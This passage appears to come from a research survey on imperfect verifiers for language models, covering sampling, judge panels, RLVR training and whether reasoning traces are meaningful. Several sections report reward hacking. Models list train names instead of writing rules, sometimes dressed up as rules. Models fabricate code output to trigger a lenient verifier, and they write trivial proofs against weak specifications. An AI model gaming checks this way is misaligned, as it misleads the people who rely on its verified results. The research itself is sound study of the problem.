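This is the acceptance formula in another form. With p = 0.2, a = 1 and f = 0.05, it gives 17%, the complement of the earlier 83%. The paper's analysis adds more when there is such a limit, since a target that the generator almost never produces is then out of reach. As the limit loosens, the shortfall from the best permitted result first grows, because the target moves further from what the generator does on its own. The shortfall may then shrink if a is large enough relative to f, and finally it levels off. Resampling until acceptance moves too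 far from the generator to stay within a tight limit, so the paper proposes a version that sometimes returns a candidate the verifier rejected.

Extra sampling can still be useful. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports that when Gemini 1.5 Pro randomly sampled answers and verified them itself, scaling up the process brought sustained gains, enough to overtake OpenAI's o1-preview. Accuracy can keep rising over many samples before it nears its limit, and more careful checking can raise that limit by lowering f.

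### Checking unfinished answers

A step-level verifier scores an answer while the generator is still writing it, which can save a lot of work. If only one complete answer in a billion would pass, sampling complete answers is impractical, but good guidance at each step might lead the generator to a passing answer quickly. However, small errors can accumulate over many steps.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a small example. A generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and the user wants strings without c. An ideal step verifier would score each partial string by its chance of ending up acceptable, and a and b would be equally likely at every step. Suppose instead that the verifier's scores are 10% too high for partial strings ending in a. A method that picks each letter according to these scores will choose a about 52.4%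 of the time. The bias is too small to notice in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 will have about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, far more than chance would explain. Every string is still acceptable, so the error only changes how often each acceptable string appears. In another of their examples, the verifier's scores arrive one step late and don't help in choosing the next step.

Later scores can still reveal that the previous step was a mistake, so Rohatgi and colleagues let the generator undo steps. Their method, VGB, repeatedly chooses at random between adding a step and deleting the last one. It favours adding steps that have high probability under the generator and high scores from the verifier, and the probability of deletion also depends on the verifier's scores. They prove that if every step score is within a fixed factor of the ideal one, and an exact check scores the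 finished answer, VGB's finished answers come as close as desired to the right distribution, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length. For scores that are accurate only on average, with no exact final check, they prove the weaker result that VGB doesn't make typical good answers much rarer than they should be.

A final check is "exact" here if it measures exactly what the user wants. If the final check is a partial test suite, the method samples faithfully from the generator's possible outputs that pass the tests, including incorrect ones. The acceptance formula then gives the share of these passing outputs that are correct. Backtracking can repair mistakes in the guidance but not gaps in the final specification.

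Simpler search methods guided by a verifier can do worse than unguided sampling. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* compares guided search with plain repeated sampling for two 7-billion-parameter models on school and competition mathematics. Guided search did better with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and it eventually fell behind. The study attributes this to verifiers that misjudge lines of reasoning. If a search discards a sound line of reasoning early, it can't continue that line to an answer, while plain sampling might still reach the same answer.

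### Stronger generators and extra judges

A test suite's false positive rate f depends on which wrong programs the generator writes. Iyengar measured it for 17 models on HumanEval, again using the extended tests as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The models ranked almost the same by f as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. Ten models on MBPP showed the same pattern.

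This result is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often, which Iyengar describes it as replicating, because the two concern different rates. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and has f = 1.5%, while a strong one is right 85% of the time and has f = 31%. By the acceptance formula, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model has the lower rate because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each is far more likely to pass the tests. Its mistakes probably pass more often because they are subtler, and a few simple tests catch only crude ones.

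The comparison is worrying for anyone who upgrades a generator but keeps the old tests, because the stronger model's accepted outputs would be less trustworthy on tasks where both models are equally unlikely to be right.

Reward models showed a similar effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from one with 8 billion. Iyengar then reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed. After that, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about the number expected by chance. Users can make this adjustment with a reward model but not with a pass-or-fail test suite, which has no threshold.

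Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the limit on accuracy exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong outputs by a larger factor than that of correct ones. In one of his examples, 40% of outputs are correct, and every judge accepts the same 90% of them. Of the wrong outputs, 60% are deceptive, and any given judge accepts these 75% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. The limit is 56% with a single judge. A majority vote among very many judges accepts all the deceptive outputs, and the limit drops to 50%.

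Iyengar tested this on real judges using a set of verdicts from eight language models, released with Weaver, a system for combining weak judges. The table compares one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict of nine such calls.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
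| Share of tasks where the limit fell | 61% | not given |
| Share of tasks where the limit rose | not given | 86% |
| Change in success rate, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting accepted them too. This did little harm, since the average limit hardly moved, but the eight extra calls were mostly a waste of money. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less and voting clearly helped, especially when there were many candidates. Shared mistakes can therefore make a larger panel worse, but in these data they mostly kept it from helping.

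### Where to spend the computation

The best choice depends on the generator, the verifier and the tasks, so Iyengar advises measuring them before scaling up. In the pilot for the method, SPLIT, someone draws samples on representative tasks (typically 8 to 64 per task) and labels which are correct. SPLIT uses these labeled samples to estimate how task difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs and how far errors overlap. It then predicts the success rate for each way of dividing the budget between generators, samples and checks, and picks the best.

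On tasks outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH with a simulated verifier, because a small budget couldn't buy even one sample from it but could buy three from a smaller model. With real tests on programming-contest problems, SPLIT beat that rule by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

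Using a verifier can be worse than using none, as results from software agents show. In SWE-bench Verified, agents write patches to resolve 500 real issues from GitHub projects. One agent resolved 32.5% of the issues it attempted with a single patch each. When a language model judge had to approve the patch with a score of at least 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no other patch to fall back on. SPLIT used no judge when there was one patch, a lenient threshold when there were two, and a stricter one when there were four or more. These figures count a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's own tests. If those tests have gaps like HumanEval's, some issues counted as resolved aren't, and a planner that relies on such labels will optimise for passing the tests.

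More attempts don't help if no generator can solve the task. Of the benchmark's 500 issues, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 submitted systems. Mixing different generators also helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because they tend to fail on the same problems. For two models on MATH, the gain was 1.6 points rather than 5.

The acceptance formula also implies that a system should stop working on a task once a candidate passes, since later accepted candidates are no more reliable than the first. On the programming-contest problems, stopping at the first accepted candidate gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

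In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove a related rule for a large pool of tasks and a fixed budget. It is better to attempt every task once, remove those that pass, and repeat with the rest than to work on each task until it succeeds, which may use up the whole budget on one very hard task. Working in rounds tends to clear the easier tasks early. The rule holds for imperfect verifiers as long as the rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting add up to less than 1, which is equivalent to a being greater than f.

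## Whether training against a check teaches the task

Choosing among outputs doesn't change the generator, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's verdicts to update the generator's parameters. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 models and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR. A model that does well in this training may have learned the task or only how to pass the check.

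### One round of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide each round of the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), into four steps:

1. *Sampling.* The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. *Scoring.* The verifier gives each accepted answer a reward of 1 and each rejected answer 0.
3. *Comparison.* The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage". If the verifier accepts two of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6.
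4. *Update.* The program adjusts the parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely.

If the verifier accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The verifier usually checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer earns the full reward.

### What enters the parameters

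Kambhampati's group describes this training as compiling the verifier's signal into the model. That description is fair, but the signal is only a one or a zero for each sampled answer. The calculation doesn't use the reason for a rejection, such as the input on which a program failed. A correct answer and a false positive get the same reward, so comparing sampled answers within a group doesn't favour either.

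A standard result, which Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as their baseline, shows where this would lead under ideal conditions. Engineers often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β)

Training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 6% of the time and one wrong answer, which the verifier also accepts, 2% of the time. Training can raise the accepted total from 8% to nearly 100%, but the ratio remains three to one, so the trained model is wrong about 25% of the time. Sampling from the original model until the verifier accepts an answer would give the same result. Under these conditions, training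 saves the user from drawing and checking many answers, and it builds the verifier's mistakes into the model along with its correct verdicts.

Actual training can do better or worse than this, partly because a network uses the same parameters for every problem. Rad and colleagues analyze each problem separately and conclude that RLVR can't teach an answer the model has no chance of producing. That limit is less strict for a real network, since practice on one problem can make the answer to another more likely.

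### Rules about trains

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward from a check without doing the intended task. Some models have done it by tampering with the tests, but a model can also give an honest-looking answer that passes only because the check leaves out a requirement. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind with puzzles about trains.

Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The task is to write a short logical rule that captures the pattern. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could also answer that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, which labels both trains correctly but can't be used to label any other train.

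*Extensional verification* applies the answer to the given trains and compares the labels, so it accepts both the rule about red cars and the list. *Isomorphic verification* applies the same answer after renaming every train and car, with colours and other properties unchanged. The rule still works, but the list fails because no train is called train 0 any more. The model answers only once and is never shown the new names. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check and fails the isomorphic one.

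Each model received 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The last column of the table shows the share of the hardest puzzles on which the model's answer passed the isomorphic check.

| Model | Shortcuts, all puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
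| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Under the extensional check alone, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hardest puzzles, well ahead of GPT-5, but it actually solved 3%. More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles, and GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more computation. Some answers were written as rules but named individual cars in their conditions. Helff and colleagues suspect that training rewarded concealment, but a model might write its answer as a rule because the task requires one, without trying to hide anything.

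The researchers say that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts. None of the models without this training took any, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. But two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took none, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. A better comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training and began to take shortcuts, although at a rate of only 13 in 1,000.

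A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the extensional check and the other with the isomorphic check. They scored both copies on both checks, with a maximum of 10 points. In the extensional run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero.

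### Whether the richer check taught the rule

The experiment shows that changing the check changed what the model learned. The effect goes beyond filtering, because the second copy never developed the habit of listing, whereas a filter would have had to keep rejecting lists. This does not necessarily mean that a richer verifier gives a model the meaning of its task.

However, the gap compares the two checks with each other, not with the task, so a model that solved no puzzles would also have a gap of zero. The isomorphic check is also incomplete. In the example with two trains, the rule "a train goes east unless it carries a blue car" passes both checks, but it disagrees with the rule about red cars on a train with only green cars. With more trains, a model could still list the eastbound ones by describing each train's exact combination of colours, lengths and loads, and renaming wouldn't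 expose this. Testing the answer on new trains might, but somebody would have to choose the trains and decide how to label them.

The isomorphic check also contains no more facts about trains than the extensional one. It adds only the requirement that names shouldn't matter, which Helff and colleagues included because they already knew what a general rule is. People who think all the meaning comes from the verifier's builders can therefore accept the result. People who think feedback gives a model's states a function can accept it too, since training rewarded the second copy for tracking colours instead of names. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a check can remove a shortcut from training if its designers have thought of the difference between the shortcut and the task.

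### Random errors

Other experiments seem to show that a verifier's mistakes hardly matter. Rad and colleagues explain why this can happen when the mistakes are random. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, they define

J = a − f

On average, a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore moves towards correct answers if J is positive, moves towards wrong answers if J is negative, and favours neither if J is zero. In this analysis, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result as long as J is positive.

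Resampling does much worse with the same error rates. If a generator is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, resampling reaches only 17% accuracy. Training could in theory reach 100%, because J is 0.95. This advantage depends on whether the verifier's errors are random. If it has a fresh 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer each time, any particular wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.05 and a correct one gets 1, so over many rounds training settles on the correct answer. If the verifier always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, each of those gets a reward of 1 every time, and repetition can't separate them from correct answers.

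Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups of answers to the same problem, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score with clean rewards, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. Those differences are smaller than the uncertainty, as the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of noise because it flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so when a fifth of groups are affected, the average update keeps 60% of its normal strength. At a 10% error rate, reversing single answers or single tests did more harm than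 reversing whole groups.

Tolerance to random errors also depends on the model and the training budget. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of problems had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% when none did. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4. In Rad and colleagues' own runs with J at 0.3, accuracy ended at about 15% or 16%, compared with 20.8% without noise. Even if noise only slows learning, it lowers final accuracy when training stops before the model has caught up.

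Scores can rise even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one likely contributor is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest for over half of MATH-500. A better benchmark score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the verifier taught the model anything about the task. This affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

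### Errors a model can learn to trigger

An error is *systematic* when it depends on some feature of the problem or the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise accurate verifier for long sums of decimals and trained two small models against it.

When the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers, the models mostly worked around it. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, and its accuracy rose as usual, but later.

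False positives were more harmful. When the verifier accepted any roughly correct sum, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so training no longer pushed the model toward exact answers, and accuracy levelled off below that of clean training. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. When that word was a polite opening, accuracy stopped at about 64%, compared with 86% under clean training. When it was the name of a programming language, accuracy fell below 1% because the model began to write imitation code and make up the code's output.

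Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how the rewarded feature relates to correct work. They take the answers with the feature that the model produces before training and average the advantages a perfect verifier would give them. If the average is positive, as it was for features that tended to accompany good arithmetic, rewarding the feature usually leads to a plateau. If it is negative and the feature is common from the start, training usually collapses. A rare feature with a negative average tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

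The verifier's overall error rate does not predict these outcomes. When the researchers halved the range of approximate sums the verifier accepted, by allowing errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start but the results got worse, apparently because the model learned to err in that direction. With a perfect verifier on one step in ten, improvement was delayed instead of stalling, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the model still used the rewarded feature alongside correct work.

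### Why some false positives don't spread

Real test suites also make systematic errors, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such errors affect training and preregistered the main analysis. Two sets of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 Python tasks. One set used the original tests for rewards, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task.

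The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. False positives didn't become more common during training. Zhang audited all 2,821 of them and found that about 48% were wrong programs, while most of the rest came from faulty extra tests or inputs. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and didn't teach it to exploit the tests, much as the baseline of unchanged proportions predicts.

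Two smaller models from other families gave similar results. But the runs lasted only 400 steps, and both versions of the main model improved by less than 3 points on new tasks from the same collection, so the runs could have shown only a small advantage from better tests. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

Systematic error alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. Li and colleagues propose that it also matters whether the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every answer's probability exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem. In some runs that answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for all 64.

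Before training, about 13% of the probability of giving an accepted answer came from wrong answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the check accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share after training averaged 16%, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. In a version of this second case that sampled groups of answers, as GRPO normally does, the share rose by 66 percentage points. The results differ because the problems share parameters. Training on a problem where the check accepts a given wrong answer pushes the network towards that answer on every problem, and training on a problem where the check rejects it pushes the network away. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the share no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer.

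Two repairs to a verifier removed the same number of errors. The repair that removed an error shared across problems led to 98.7% accuracy, while the one that removed scattered errors led to 90.9%. With a larger learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points.

This could reconcile the conflicting studies. Zhang's wrong programs each pass the tests for one task, so few other tasks reward them. Listing the trains passes the extensional check on every puzzle, so every puzzle rewards it. Li and colleagues offer their account only as a hypothesis about real language models. Their network has about 100,000 parameters, and the result depends partly on the learning rate. A shared error in their experiment is also one identical pair of digits, whereas the train puzzles share a way of answering.

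### Proof checkers with weak specifications

If a formal verifier's software is correct, all its false positives are systematic, because they come from gaps in the specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) found that training against a specification with such gaps can produce high rewards. The paper uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier similar to Verus.

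Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming problems. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. Programs that altered the specification or switched verification off earned 0. On 265 other problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, so between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at that peak.

Tan then read the programs for five of those problems. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned zero. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model's program called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications, but neither showed that the model could solve the problem described in English. The programs had also become short and repetitive as training went on.

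Tan had a language model rate the problems for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the English, and for how much of the solution it gave away. In a new run on the 1,149 problems that passed this filter, the reward peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097. The new problems were also harder, came from more sources and used a different answer format, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from weak specifications. Five problems are too few to settle that either. Later training on the filtered problems, which let the model read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times, raised the share that verified from 9.7% to 31.1%. So the model could still improve after the filter removed the easiest shortcuts, though the filter relied on a language model's ratings and will have missed some.

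### What the training record leaves open

Reward can rise while correctness falls, even without a sudden collapse. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of a model's answers, and 30% of those are wrong. The model is then correct 28% of the time. If acceptance rises to 60% but 60% of the accepted answers are now wrong, the model is correct only 24% of the time, even though its reward has risen steadily.

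Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that nobody can detect from the training record alone whether a verifier has accepted wrong answers. Two versions of a task can have the same problems and the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in one version and some wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same rewards and the records are identical. A monitoring program that uses only the record therefore raises alarms equally often in both. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

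The proof allows any accepted answer to be right or wrong. In practice, someone who reads a list of train names can see at once that it isn't a general rule, but only by using knowledge of the task that the extensional check doesn't contain, so the theorem still holds.

Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After RLVR, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. They designed the task to produce this failure and had first trained the model on examples that included the shortcut, so the figures don't show how often it happens elsewhere.

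The researchers then added audits that showed whether an accepted answer was correct, and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits were easy to supply because the researchers had the full rules for replacing the digits. For a task that nobody has written down completely, a person who understands it would have to judge the sampled answers.

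## Whether checking answers gives meaning to the steps before them

Suppose a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 78, and then answers 408. The second step is wrong, since 17 × 4 is 68. But the answer is right, so a verifier that checks only the answer gives the full reward. The tokens before the answer are called *intermediate tokens*, or often a chain of thought or reasoning trace. People tend to read them as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers disagree about whether training against answer checks makes that reading any more reliable.

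### Mazes with checkable steps

Traces in ordinary language can run to many pages, and nobody has an exact test of whether they are correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to imitate A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

A* keeps an "open" list of cells it could explore next. It scores each cell by adding the number of steps from the start and the distance to the goal ignoring walls. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the list. The trace records every operation. For example, the line "create 3 5 c4 c7" adds the cell at (3, 5), which is 4 steps from the start and at least 7 from the goal. A checking program replays the trace and marks it invalid at the first error, such as entering a wall, closing a cell that isn't on the open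 list, or giving a final path that differs from the one the trace leads to.

The models had about 380 million parameters, and all the mazes were grids of 30 by 30 cells. One model trained on 500,000 mazes with a single route between any two cells, and another on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. Each was tested on 1,000 new mazes of the kind it trained on. The single-route model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those correct answers came after a valid trace. The random-wall model found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of its correct answers came after a valid trace.

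The single-route model's 97.7% on familiar mazes indicates a close connection between valid traces and correct answers, especially since a single error invalidates even a very long trace. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two are only loosely connected. The connection did weaken on harder mazes in a smaller experiment, where the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes about as hard as those in training to 51.8% on the hardest. In about 8% of the single-route model's responses across five kinds of maze, the trace obeyed the rules of A* but the final path didn't match the trace.

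### Traces from the wrong maze

The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each training maze came with its own correct path and a trace from a different maze. They also trained each model further with GRPO, basing the reward only on its answers. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the kind it had trained on.

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among them | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid traces among them after GRPO |
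|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-route, matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Single-route, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random-wall, matching traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random-wall, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A single-route model trained on paths without traces was right only 10% of the time, so the swapped traces helped a lot even though they described the wrong maze. On cave-like mazes, which neither random-wall model had trained on, the model trained with swapped traces was right 95.4% of the time and the one trained with matching traces 62.1%. The random-wall result held up with different initial parameters and with different shuffles of the traces.

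When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They infer that consistent traces help a model more than correct ones do. They speculate that intermediate tokens work like an addition to the prompt, which can make the right answer more likely whether or not a person can interpret the tokens.

Trace length was no better as a sign of reasoning. The model wrote longer traces when A* needed more work on single-route mazes, but not on random-wall mazes. When the researchers removed the walls around the start and goal, which makes the problem trivial, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and often wrote until it ran out of space.

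These experiments show that a model can become accurate without meaningful steps. But a model with matching traces may solve mazes differently, and its answers may depend on those traces. Testing this requires changing the model's trace and checking whether its answer changes.

### Question answering, and what readers should trust

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati split ordinary-language questions into smaller problems with checkable answers, then trained existing models on correct traces followed by correct answers. The smallest Llama model still wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer on up to 5.5% of the questions in the bAbI dataset, 51.8% in CoTemp and 94.8% in MARCO. Such large differences suggest that the checked steps covered most of the work needed to answer the questions in bAbI but very little of it in MARCO.

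Correct answers also commonly followed incorrect traces. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed those trained on correct traces. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces generally produced the most accurate models, but people rated those traces the hardest to interpret.

In their 2026 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues use such results to advise users to verify a solution themselves, or with an external verifier, instead of trusting its trace. They also cite an experiment with people who couldn't check an answer themselves. Seeing the trace, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept the answer even when it was wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace may sometimes make sense to a reader, and they don't object to research on how its tokens help the model.

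This advice works well for mazes, where anyone can check a proposed path by following it. It is harder to apply to a forecast or a medical opinion, which may have no sound verifier. In a mathematical proof, the steps are part of the solution, so verifying the solution means verifying them.

Results from small models trained from scratch may also not hold for larger ones. An appendix to *Beyond Semantics* repeats the swap with Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a large body of text, using A* traces written in English. On single-route mazes with long corridors, a type absent from the training data, the model was right 99.3% of the time after training on correct traces, 78.2% with no traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. Every correct answer from the model trained on correct traces followed a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main findings,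 but on these mazes correct traces clearly helped and swapped ones didn't. On the cave-like mazes, though, the model trained without traces did best.

### The case that answer checks reward good reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers also improves the steps that lead to them. Their main assumption is that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

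Suppose a model reasons correctly on 20% of its attempts at a problem. Correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning gives it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. In GRPO, attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of about +0.97 and those with flawed reasoning about −0.24, so training should favour correct reasoning.

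The maze results suggest that the share of correct reasoning does not keep rising as training continues, contrary to what Wen and colleagues infer. Before GRPO, about 46% of the random-wall model's responses had both a valid trace and a correct path. That share rose to 54% halfway through training and then fell to 39%. Over the same period, the share of invalid traces that preceded a correct path rose from about a fifth to about four fifths. Valid traces were still more likely to precede a correct path, as the inference assumes, but this advantage wasn't enough to keep them common in a network that uses the same parameters for every maze.

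Evidence from larger models better supports Wen and colleagues. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR-trained version, and counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. On the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competition problems, the trained model stayed ahead for every K up to 1,024. The original model caught up when they counted answers alone, and inspection showed that it often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

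The result depends on the reliability of the 8-billion-parameter model that judged whether the reasoning was correct. The researchers ran this judge several times on each trace and checked some verdicts by hand. The benefit was less apparent on two easier sets of problems and absent on a third that contained many physics problems. The model being trained came to answer most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, in which case training may reinforce the flaws.

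### Whether the steps affect the answer

A step can be correct and still play no part in producing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting a reasoning trace off at each token and making the model answer immediately. A trace has low *causal importance* if the probability of the model's original answer hardly changes wherever they cut. They also measured *sufficiency* by deleting the answer from the trace and asking GPT-4o-mini to infer it, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts agree.

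One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. It measured the causal importance of the written steps (how much they affect the model's answer) and their sufficiency (whether they are enough to reach an answer). Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both were very low after training, a model trained to answer without writing steps did about as well or better. The steps seem to have mattered little on those tasks because the model could do them without writing any.

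Low causal importance has more than one explanation. A model might work out the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spend the rest checking it. Most cuts would then leave the answer unchanged, so average importance would be low even though the opening steps were essential.

On the teleosemantic account, intermediate tokens could acquire content if training kept them because they helped produce accepted answers. This is most plausible for tasks where cutting the trace changes the answer. Even then, the content need not match what the words mean in English. In the swapped-trace mazes, "create 3 5" may help the model in some way, but it can't do so by describing a search of the maze the model was given.

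### Checking the steps themselves

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean during training. Each problem gives some premises and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes an argument for the statement, then one against it, and then one that the premises don't settle the matter. The first two can include a formal proof for Lean to check. In a problem about whether a man called Elian has bad taste, Lean accepts a proof that he doesn't. Training rewards each argument separately for its verdict and for its consistency with the final answer, and rewards the first two for a valid proof. Each argument's reward affects only the tokens in that argument.

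The table shows average accuracy on 1,700 problems from six collections, using Qwen3-8B.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No Lean translation of the problem | 80.7% |
| Lean translation added, no training | 90.0% |
| Trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Trained with rewards for the whole response | 92.7% |
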